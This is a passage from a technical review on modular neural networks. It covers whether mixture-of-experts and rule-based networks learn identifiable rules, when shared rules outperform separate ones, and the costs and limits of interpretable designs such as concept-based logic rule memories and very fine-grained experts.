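If the rules from two runs pair up well, the runs differ only in how their rules are numbered. If they don't, one run may have split a rule that the other kept whole. For example, one network might use a single rule for all changes to X, and another might use separate rules for X addition and X subtraction. You can then infer the first network's rule from the second's, but not the other way round. The second network keeps the first's boundaries and only divides the inputs more finely. The five-rule arithmetic network has a partial split of this kind, since it used two rules for Y addition.

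*Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows how groupings change with the number of experts in a network that reconstructs drawings. With five experts, one handled mainly faces and cats, and another handled cats and similar curved shapes. With 23, different experts handled different ways of drawing a cat. Neither network had one expert for all cats, because the experts divided the drawings by shape rather than subject.

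Two runs can also divide the inputs along different lines. Take the four coordinate operations (X addition, X subtraction, Y addition and Y subtraction) and a network with only two rules. Suppose that the input states which operation to perform and that both the selector and the action networks can read it. One run might divide the operations by axis, so that Rule 1 changes X and Rule 2 changes Y, each reading from the input whether to add or subtract. Another might divide them by sign, so that Rule 1 adds and Rule 2 subtracts, each reading which coordinate to change. Both networks can be right every time. With 500 examples of each operation, their picks compare as follows:

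| | Run 2, Rule 1 (adds) | Run 2, Rule 2 (subtracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, Rule 1 (changes X) | 500 | 500 |
| Run 1, Rule 2 (changes Y) | 500 | 500 |

Renumbering the rules doesn't help, because the networks agree on 50 per cent of examples under either pairing, and an analyst can't use one network's choice of rule to predict the other's. Yet each network has a perfect selection table if the examples are sorted by the right property. An analyst who saw only one network would say that it had discovered the two axes if it was the first, or addition and subtraction if it was the second.

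Forced selection would reveal the difference. Given the points (3, 5) and (2, 4) and a request for X addition, both networks answer (5, 5). If each is forced to use its other rule, the first might perform Y addition and answer (3, 9), while the second might perform X subtraction and answer (1, 5).

A third way to pair the operations puts X addition and Y subtraction in one rule, and X subtraction and Y addition in the other. It is just as accurate, but few people would call it intuitive.

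The tie between axis and sign depends on the action networks' inputs. If they receive only the two points, as in the original coordinate task, no rule can get both of its operations right. For the points above, the smallest possible average squared error is then 10 for a division by axis and 5 for a division by sign. The third pairing also gives 5, so accuracy still doesn't single out an intuitive division.

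### The best number of rules

Didolkar and colleagues tried one, two, four and six rules on the stacked blocks. Two rules (plus the null rule) worked best when every slot could change at once, and four worked best when the system changed one slot at a time. The blocks and the laws of motion were the same in both cases, which suggests that the number of rules doesn't reflect the number of physical laws in the data.

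The parallel version had a lower error than the sequential one, at 1.25 against 1.68 over 15 frames and 5.41 against 5.80 over 30 frames. The paper attributes the difference to how often each version updates a block, which has nothing to do with how many kinds of event the data contain. On that explanation, the lower error is no reason to think the parallel version's number is closer to the truth.

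*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) compares one expert with four in networks that predict how a system changes over time. The single expert did better in most of the five training runs. The four experts differed mainly in how long they retained information. Using them improved predictions of chaotic behaviour but worsened predictions of simpler behaviour.

### When one rule is better than two

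A shared rule is trained on more examples than a separate one, but its fit is a compromise between situations that call for slightly different actions. Theorem 2 of *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* gives the exact trade-off for a linear model.

Suppose that there are $M$ roles, meaning situations that each call for some action, and that the correct output in role $a$ is a fixed multiple $A_a$ of the input. The network has to estimate $A_a$ from $n$ noisy examples. The derivation then takes four steps:

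1. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the inputs have an average square of 1, the estimate for a single role has an expected squared error of $V = \sigma^2/n$.
2. If $g$ roles share a rule, the rule uses the average of their estimates. Averaging reduces the error from noise to $V/g$ per role, which comes to $V$ for all $g$ roles together. Each rule therefore adds $V$ to the total error, however many roles it serves.
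3. Sharing also causes bias. The shared rule aims at the average of the true multiples in its group, so each role's error includes the squared distance from its own multiple to that average.
4. Merging two groups of roles, $G$ and $H$, removes one rule and so saves $V$. It also increases the bias, by an amount that depends on the sizes of the groups and on the distance between their averages, $\bar{A}_G$ and $\bar{A}_H$.

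Merging lowers the expected error exactly when the added bias is smaller than the saving:

$$\frac{|G|\,|H|}{|G|+|H|}\,\big\|\bar{A}_G - \bar{A}_H\big\|^2 < V.$$

For example, let the true multiples be 1.0 for light blocks and 1.5 for heavy ones, with a noise variance of 1. The left side is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, and $V$ is $1/n$, so the two sides are equal at eight examples per role. Below eight, one shared rule predicts better on average, and above eight, two separate rules do:

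| Examples per role | Error with two rules | Error with one rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.068 |

The best number of rules therefore depends on the world, the amount of data and the size of the rules. If inputs and outputs are vectors with $d$ and $p$ numbers, each rule has $pd$ multiples to estimate and $V$ becomes $pd\sigma^2/n$. If two rules have 100 multiples each and differ by 0.5 in just one, they are worth separating only when there are more than 800 examples per role.

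With a third role, whose true multiple is 2.0, the best grouping need not be unique. A single rule is best with one or two examples per role, two rules are best with three to seven, and three rules are best with more than eight. When two rules are best, the middle role can join either neighbour with the same expected error, so a network could reasonably learn either grouping.

The choice between one rule and two can also be too crude. The same paper considers estimates partway between separate and shared ones. With two roles and eight examples each, the halfway estimate has an error of 0.094, a quarter less than either alternative. The best solution in that case is two similar rules, and counting them as one or two would be somewhat arbitrary.

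These results assume someone fixes the groups before seeing the data, but a router learns its groups from the same data as the rules. They also cover only the error on a single step, and sharing can reduce that error while making the final result worse. In one of the paper's examples, three steps have true values of ½, −1 and ½, and the final result is the first minus twice the second plus the third, which is 3. With one shared estimate for all three steps, the estimated final result is always 0. Sharing lowers the average squared error per step from 1 to 0.83 but raises the squared error of the final result from 6 to 9.

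The paper's small Transformers showed a similar gap. With 64 training sequences, sharing experts across layers lowered the error on single steps in all ten pairs of runs but had no clear effect on final answers. With more data, the effect on final answers was larger, but its direction varied from run to run.

Experiments on language models provide some less direct evidence that extra experts need extra data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares a 64-expert model with an ordinary network, averaging over five runs. With fresh data, the 64-expert model predicted new web text better (a loss of 4.53 against 4.86, where lower is better). When the training data were highly repetitive, it did worse (6.04 against 5.27), although it fitted the training data far more closely. One would expect this if splitting the parameters among experts made overfitting easier, but the comparison doesn't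 test the merging criterion.

### Networks whose true operations are known

Even with unlimited data, training may not find the best way to divide a task among rules. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 known operations. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label, and the label determines which weighted sum of the numbers is correct. Each network with separate rules (which the paper calls modules) had as many rules as operations. The team made five tasks for each setting and trained five networks on each task.

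They measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that the network neglects some of its rules. If $R$ is the number of rules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to rule $m$, the worst-case measure is

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

Poor specialisation means the rules don't correspond to the operations. One measure of this is the distance between the network's selection table and the nearest perfect one-to-one table, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. Another divides the mutual information between rules and operations by its maximum and subtracts the result from one.

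Suppose a network with four rules never uses one of them and uses another for two operations. Its collapse score is 1, the worst possible, but its mutual-information score for poor specialisation is only 0.25. A network that uses all four rules equally for every operation has a collapse score of 0 and a poor-specialisation score of 1.

Mittal and colleagues compared networks that learned which rule to select with networks in which they had assigned one rule to each operation. The assigned networks usually performed best, especially when there were many operations. The other networks could in principle have learned the same assignment, but typically didn't, and collapse and specialisation both got worse as the number of operations grew. Giving the selector only the label, without the two numbers that might interfere with the selection, helped only slightly.

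Scarce data can't explain this result, because every training step used new examples. But the networks had no load balancing and blended the outputs of all their rules instead of picking one, so the result may not carry over to current mixture-of-experts models. The team also averaged its scores over training runs, so the scores don't show whether two runs on the same task failed in the same way. The study does show that a correct division can exist and improve performance, yet still be hard to find through training.

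### What changes from run to run

In large models, individual selections are very hard to reproduce. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small language models with 16 experts per layer, four of which process each token. Xin kept the starting values, the data and its order the same, and changed only how the work was divided among processors, which alters the order in which they add numbers and so the rounding in the last digit. The models predicted text equally well, but in 92 per cent of cases they selected a different set of experts for the same token in the same layer. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect.

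The runs first diverge mainly where two experts have almost equal scores for the last place. After 16 training steps, rounding had changed at most about one selection in 1,000, and nearly all of these were such near-ties. The affected tokens then trained different experts, and the differences spread. When Xin changed the division of work a tenth of the way through training, about 60 per cent of selections differed at the end, compared with only 15 per cent when the change came 84 per cent of the way through.

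The figure of 92 per cent may overstate how much the models differ, because it counts a set as changed if even one of its four experts is different. If each expert independently had a 53 per cent chance of keeping its place, 92 per cent of the sets would change. In models with 64 experts, 16 of which process each token, virtually every set changed, but 97 per cent would change even if each expert had an 80 per cent chance of staying. Xin also compared experts by number, so two experts that swapped functions during training would count as a difference. The experiment shows that a list of which expert handled which token is valid for only one trained model, but the experts' functions could still be similar across models.

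Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, directly compared what individual experts do in models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. They described each expert by the 20 words its output promotes most, then looked for the most similar expert in a model trained from a different random start. The average overlap (shared words divided by all the words on either list) was 0.15 for one design and 0.13 for another, or about five shared words out of 20.

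The overlap between the two runs is about five times what chance would produce, rather than the reported 500 times. The reported figure assumes a chance overlap of 0.0003, which is the expected overlap of two random lists from a vocabulary of 32,000 words. But the measured overlap is for the best match out of 1,024, and the best of 1,024 random lists would usually share one word, for an overlap of about 0.03. An overlap five times chance suggests that the two runs learned some similar jobs but not the same set of experts. The experts' weights were no more alike than random ones, but this is weak evidence that the experts differ, since separately trained models can use different coordinates.

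*PRISM* (2026) reports more stable results for a vision model that learns from several existing models, its teachers. After the researchers matched experts across runs, every run showed the same broad association between teachers and groups of experts. The association was sharp in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one. The greater stability isn't surprising, because a few teachers are a much coarser set of categories than the words in a vocabulary.

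### Equal quality from different designs

Networks with different routing designs can also predict text equally well. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained five designs, three times each. One design selects 12 experts at once, and another selects four experts three times, updating the token in between. Perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.72 across all 15 runs, and a statistical test confirmed that every pair of designs was equal to within about one point.

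By the end of training, the design with three rounds selected nearly the same four experts in each round. It therefore used about four experts per token, compared with 12 in the first design, but predicted text almost as well.

All five designs choose experts by the angle between vectors, and the result doesn't extend to every router. A standard linear router reached a lower perplexity, 32.76, but it had five times as many routing parameters. Giving the angle-based router the same number of routing parameters closed two thirds of the gap.

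Equal quality also doesn't mean that the experts within a trained model are interchangeable. In the companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocking one expert associated with words about time made such words a third less likely, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking experts associated with numbers or with connecting words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing. An expert can have a real function in one model even if another model has no equivalent expert.

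### When the rules are determined

A network's parts are identifiable if its behaviour, or the data, uniquely determines what they are. Tran and colleagues prove a result of this kind for mixtures of experts. Suppose two mixtures give the same output for every input, and more than one expert processes each input. If the experts within each mixture are sufficiently different, and the router's weights meet a similar condition, the two mixtures must have the same experts, though possibly numbered differently. Matching experts need to agree only on inputs the router sends them, since their response to other inputs never affects the output.

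The proof relies on the way the router blends the experts' outputs, so it doesn't cover systems that pick one expert at a time, such as Neural Production Systems, which apply one rule at a time to each slot. Among such systems, the networks that divide four operations by axis or by sign give the same answers with different rules. Even where the proof applies, its condition of identical outputs is hard to meet. Xin's models had almost the same average error, but they agreed on the most likely next token only 69 per cent of the time.

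The data can also leave the rules undetermined. If the training examples contain only X additions and Y subtractions, dividing them by axis gives the same groups as dividing them by sign, and more examples of the same two kinds won't separate the two rules. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) makes this point about networks that infer which variables influence the links between others. When two candidate variables always vary together, the data can't show which one is responsible. Resolving this requires different data, such as some X subtractions, whereas more of the same data was enough in the example of light and heavy blocks.

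Training runs could agree on rules that don't match the world. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* distinguishes between training always leading to the same representation and that representation matching the process that generated the data. Light and heavy blocks follow two different rules, but with four examples of each, a designer who wanted the lowest expected error would give every network one rule for both kinds. All the runs would then agree on the wrong number of rules.

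## What changes when the rules themselves can be read?

When each rule is a small neural network, people can't read its parameters, so researchers have to infer what the rule does from when the selector picks it and from experiments. Alternatively, they can give the rules a readable form, such as logic, and let training fill in the content. They then don't have to test whether a rule works as written, because the computer executes the written rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term self-interpretable for networks that produce an explanation together with each answer.

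### A memory of logic rules

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, built a system of this kind for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photo shows an apple. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts whether certain concepts apply to the input, such as "red", "square" and "table". People chose these concepts and labelled them in the training data.
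2. The selector, another neural network, gives each rule in a learned memory a probability.
3. The system applies the rules to the predicted concepts by ordinary logic.

A rule can require a concept to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. For example, a rule could classify something as an apple if it is red and not square, whether or not there is a table. The answer is yes if all the conditions hold and no otherwise.

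The system weights each rule's answer by its selection probability. If $p(j \mid x)$ is the probability of rule $j$ for input $x$, and $\ell_j(c)$ is 1 when the rule's conditions hold for the concepts $c$ and 0 when they don't, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \ell_j(c).$$

Suppose the memory also has a rule for green apples (not red and not square). For a photo of a red apple, the selector gives the first rule a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Only the first rule holds, so the probability of "apple" is 0.8. That weight applies only to this photo and doesn't measure how reliable the rule is or how often the system uses it. If both rules had held, the probability would have been 1, however the selector had split the weight between them.

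Accuracy alone would leave many roles undetermined. If a rule only receives red apples, it is equally accurate whether it requires red or ignores colour. Debot and colleagues therefore reward a rule for resembling the positive examples it receives. A role that matches the concept scores 1, "doesn't matter" scores 0.5, and a role that contradicts the concept scores 0, so a rule that only receives red apples learns to require red. If it receives both red and green apples, requiring either colour would produce wrong answers, so the role becomes "doesn't matter".

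*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) describes an earlier system that writes a new logic rule for every input. If a system instead keeps its rules in a fixed memory, a person can read all of them before anyone uses it.

The following table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. An example counts as correct only if the system answers all the questions about it correctly. "Concepts only" is the best of four models whose only input is the predicted concepts, and "no concepts" is an ordinary network.

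| | Memory reasoner | Concepts only | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 97.3 | 97.4 | 83.3 |
| Same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 94.7 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Three attributes of celebrity photos | 63.2 | 50.4 | 65.3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.1 | 83.8 | 88.7 |

On photos and reviews, the network with readable rules scored two to four percentage points lower than the ordinary network. It scored higher on digits, but that is weak evidence of an advantage because the ordinary network's results varied widely between runs.

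In every run on the first task, the system found the correct rules, such as "the sum is 3 if the first digit is 1 and the second is 2". It needed one rule for each of the 100 pairs of digits because logic of this form can't express addition. The rules are readable but amount to a table of sums. The small networks in Neural Production Systems can learn to add, but nobody can read how they do it.

### When the selector does the work

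The selector is still an ordinary neural network that nobody can read. Debot and colleagues prove that, with three suitable rules, it can produce any answer to any input regardless of the concepts. They present this as a strength, since poor concepts then don't limit accuracy. But they acknowledge that with these rules the selector "simply becomes a proxy" for the answer.

Something close to this happened when they reduced the concepts for the celebrity photos to a single one, stubble. For the question of whether a person has black hair, the system learned three rules: always yes, yes if there is stubble, and yes if there is no stubble. A selector that can recognise black hair could use them like this:

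| Person | Rule selected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | Always yes | Yes |
| Other hair, with stubble | Yes if there is no stubble | No |
| Other hair, without stubble | Yes if there is stubble | No |

Every answer is right, and every rule works exactly as written. A selection table by hair colour would also have a purity of 100 per cent. Yet the rules don't explain the answers, because stubble has no bearing on whether hair is black. The selector has already recognised the hair colour and picks whichever rule gives the matching answer. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules aren't meaningful.

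The same trick works with just two rules, "yes if there is stubble" and "yes if there is no stubble". For any person, exactly one of them holds, so choosing between them amounts to choosing the answer.

The problem also occurs in a milder form in the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, where the pairs 3 + 0 and 3 + 1 have identical concepts. Of the 100 pairs, 32 contain exactly one 0 or 1, and the best guess is right for half of them. Another four contain only 0s and 1s, and the best guess is right for two. A system that relied on the concepts alone could therefore get at most 82 per cent right if all the digits were equally common. The memory reasoner got 94.7 per cent, so at least 12 points came from information the selector got from the images. Its memory lists the same condition, a 3 and no other recognised digit, under both "the sum is 3" and "the sum is 4".

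Of the seven rules for a negative restaurant review, one holds for every review and three can never hold, since they require the food to be both good and bad. The other three describe plausible kinds of negative review. But a review that mentions bad food, bad service and a bad ambience but not noise satisfies one of these three as well as a rule for positive reviews, so the selector determines how it is classified.

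To measure how much the selector contributes, one could ignore it and answer yes whenever any rule in the memory holds. On the original digit task, this would give the right answer whenever the predicted concepts were right. On the one-concept photos, it would label everyone as having black hair. The drop in accuracy would show how much the readable rules leave unexplained. Selection counts would also show how often the system falls back on rules that always or never hold.

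### What readable rules make possible

One practical advantage of readable rules is that people can repair them without understanding the selector. Debot and colleagues deliberately gave a system too few rules for the digit task. It learned a rule for the sum 3 that allowed the first digit to be 1 or 3 and the second to be 0 or 2. That rule is right for 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but it also holds for 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, where the selector had to avoid it. After the researchers added a rule for 1 + 2 by hand and continued training, the system narrowed its own rule to 3 + 0.

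People can also prove what a system will never do. In a version with 12 concepts, every rule for wavy hair but one requires the person not to be bald. The exception requires all 12 concepts at once, including both baldness and blond hair. Unless the network predicts that impossible combination, it can't output "wavy hair" for someone it has classified as bald, whichever rule the selector picks. A single rule that always outputs yes would break this guarantee. The guarantee also covers only predicted concepts, about 13 per cent of which were wrong on these photos.

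### Hidden information in the concepts

Predicted concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the network gives "red" a probability of 0.91 for apples and 0.97 for fire engines. A later stage that receives these numbers can tell the two apart, but an explanation that mentions only "red" would leave out the difference in probability.

Debot and colleagues prevent this by rounding each concept to true or false before applying the rules, so the decimals can't carry extra information. But rounding doesn't restrict the selector, which usually receives a much richer representation of the input. In the complete digit task, they gave the selector only the predicted concepts, and the system still got 97 per cent right. So when the concepts contain everything the task requires, designers can restrict the selector to them without losing much accuracy. On the celebrity photos,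 where the concepts leave out information the task requires, models restricted in this way lost about 15 points.

A later version, presented in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), also learns readable rules that predict some concepts from others, such as "danger in front" from "pedestrian present". If a person corrects one concept, the correction can spread to those that depend on it. But each concept predicted this way needs its own rule selection, and those selections also use a hidden summary of the input, so the system makes more choices that can't be read.

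### From logic to formulas

Logic suits yes-or-no questions better than quantities such as the position of a falling block. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) keeps the selector but replaces the logic rules with formulas. In one version, each rule is a weighted sum of the concepts. In another, the user lists the operations they understand, such as addition and multiplication, and a search program looks for formulas that use only those. The paper reports gains of up to 65 per cent over logic rules on tasks with many concepts.

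To find the formulas, the researchers first train the selector together with ordinary small networks that serve as placeholders. The selector's choices divide the data into groups, the program searches for a formula for each group, and the formulas replace the placeholders. Someone could try this on the rules of a trained Neural Production System. If a short formula could replace a rule's network with little loss of accuracy, it would describe what the rule does far more precisely than a name based on selection counts.

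Simple formulas can require a great many rules. For weighted sums, De Santis and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to

$$M^{-2/n},$$

where $M$ is the number of rules and $n$ the number of concepts. Halving the bound takes twice as many rules with two concepts, but 32 times as many with ten. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but a person who has to read the rules would probably prefer a few complicated formulas to thousands of simple ones. Formulas don't solve the selector problem either. "The answer is 1" and "the answer is 0" are both valid weighted sums, and a selector with those two rules could act as a black-box classifier.

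### Experts that write a single direction

These systems need people to list and label the relevant concepts, which isn't feasible for everything a language model has to learn. Some researchers instead make experts so small that each might have only one meaning.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* takes this to the limit. Each expert has one vector $v$ that it reads and one vector $u$ that it writes. If $h$ is a token's hidden state, $w$ the router's weight and $\phi$ a fixed function, the expert adds

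$$w\,\phi(v \cdot h)\,u.$$

Each expert can only add more or less of the same vector, so Ternovtsii and Bilak can describe its effect by listing the words that the vector makes more likely. For one expert, the list includes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome.

Most of these experts have several meanings, even though the paper calls them "monosemantic by construction", meaning that their design gives each a single meaning. The researchers inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and classed about 15 per cent as clear specialists. Another 8 per cent respond to one kind of text, such as verb stems, and promote another, such as word endings. A further 12 per cent mostly collect common words and odd symbols, and the remaining 65 per cent have several meanings. The design guarantees each expert a single direction, but that direction can promote unrelated words at the same time.

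The word lists also describe only what an expert writes. For 62 per cent of the experts, the reading and writing vectors are nearly at right angles, so their word lists may be a poor guide to when they are active.

Several experiments removed or altered single experts. When the model continued the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", deleting one expert reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. This is a large effect, but the researchers chose the expert because the router gave it the most weight on that prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a label describes the expert accurately.

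Blocking labelled experts is a better test. Blocking the expert for place names made those names 23 per cent less likely, and the expert for words about time also passed. The experts for numbers and connecting words didn't, but according to the paper, this is because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether their labels are right.

The most convincing test replaced only the vector that the place-name expert writes. Place names became 46 per cent less likely on relevant prompts, and nothing changed on other prompts. The router and the expert's reading vector stayed the same, so the change must have come from what the expert writes.

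The team also pushed tokens towards the time expert, which made words about time more likely on 43 of 44 prompts. The result is weaker evidence about the expert itself, because the push changes the scores of every expert in the layer. They tested labels from ten categories, with effects ranging from 3 per cent for social words to several hundred per cent for time. The models had at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles, and the paper makes no claim about larger ones.

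### A quarter of a million experts per layer

Increasing the number of experts should also narrow what each one does. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) measures this in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and checking which image classes the model then gets wrong. The more experts a model had, the fewer classes each removal affected.

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so in one version each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every pairing of a first and a second half counts as an expert. An engineer can block a single expert, but editing its parameters also changes hundreds of others, because each half belongs to 512 experts.

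The published examples look much more specific than those from ordinary models. One expert responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. "Bay" goes to one expert in "Bayesian" and to another in "Bay Area". The names still need checking, because the paper labels the second "Bay" expert "Bay Areas", although the word is "Water" in seven of its ten strongest examples, as in "San Diego County Water Authority".

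Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly for that subject as for any other, then tested the experts by removing them in groups. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy on chemistry questions by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the biology experts lowered biology accuracy by 4.7. The loss was 1.2 points for physics and 0.8 for law. Most other subjects changed by less than two points. A model of this size gets only about 35 per cent of such questions right, and guessing gets 25, so a loss of five points is substantial. The 0.8-point loss for law could easily be noise. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, no expert met the criterion.

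The results for programming languages are clearer. The measure was the share of problems a model could solve in at least one of 100 attempts. Removing the experts for a language lowered this share by between 9 points (JavaScript) and 31 points (Python), while the other languages lost less than two points on average. These are good tests of whether the groups are labelled correctly, but they don't test the labels of individual experts, because a subject's group contained about 2 per cent of all experts on average, or thousands per layer.

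### What it costs

Monet's accuracy cost is small. Park and colleagues trained ordinary networks of similar size on the same amount of text and compared average scores on eight benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Approximate size | Ordinary network | Monet (better version) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| 4 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% |

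They also ran another model, Gemma 2, with part of its internal activity replaced by a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Its average fell from 57.1 per cent to at most 47.3 per cent, depending on which part they replaced. That is a large drop to accept for readable features, but a researcher who only wants to look at the features can avoid it by leaving the model's own activity in place.

The ordinary networks in the table have no experts, so they don't show what Monet loses relative to a standard mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE offers a rough comparison. After training on the same amount of text, it averaged 50.2 per cent, between the two larger Monet models. But it stores 6.9 billion parameters, uses only 1.3 billion for each token, and was trained by different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of smaller experts. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Mixture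 of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that their readable design predicts text better than GPT-2, a weak baseline from 2019.

The memory reasoner's larger drawback is the labelling it requires. The celebrity dataset has 40 labels for each of more than 200,000 photos. Neural Production Systems and ordinary mixture-of-experts models need no such labels, and their rules can learn operations that nobody has named.
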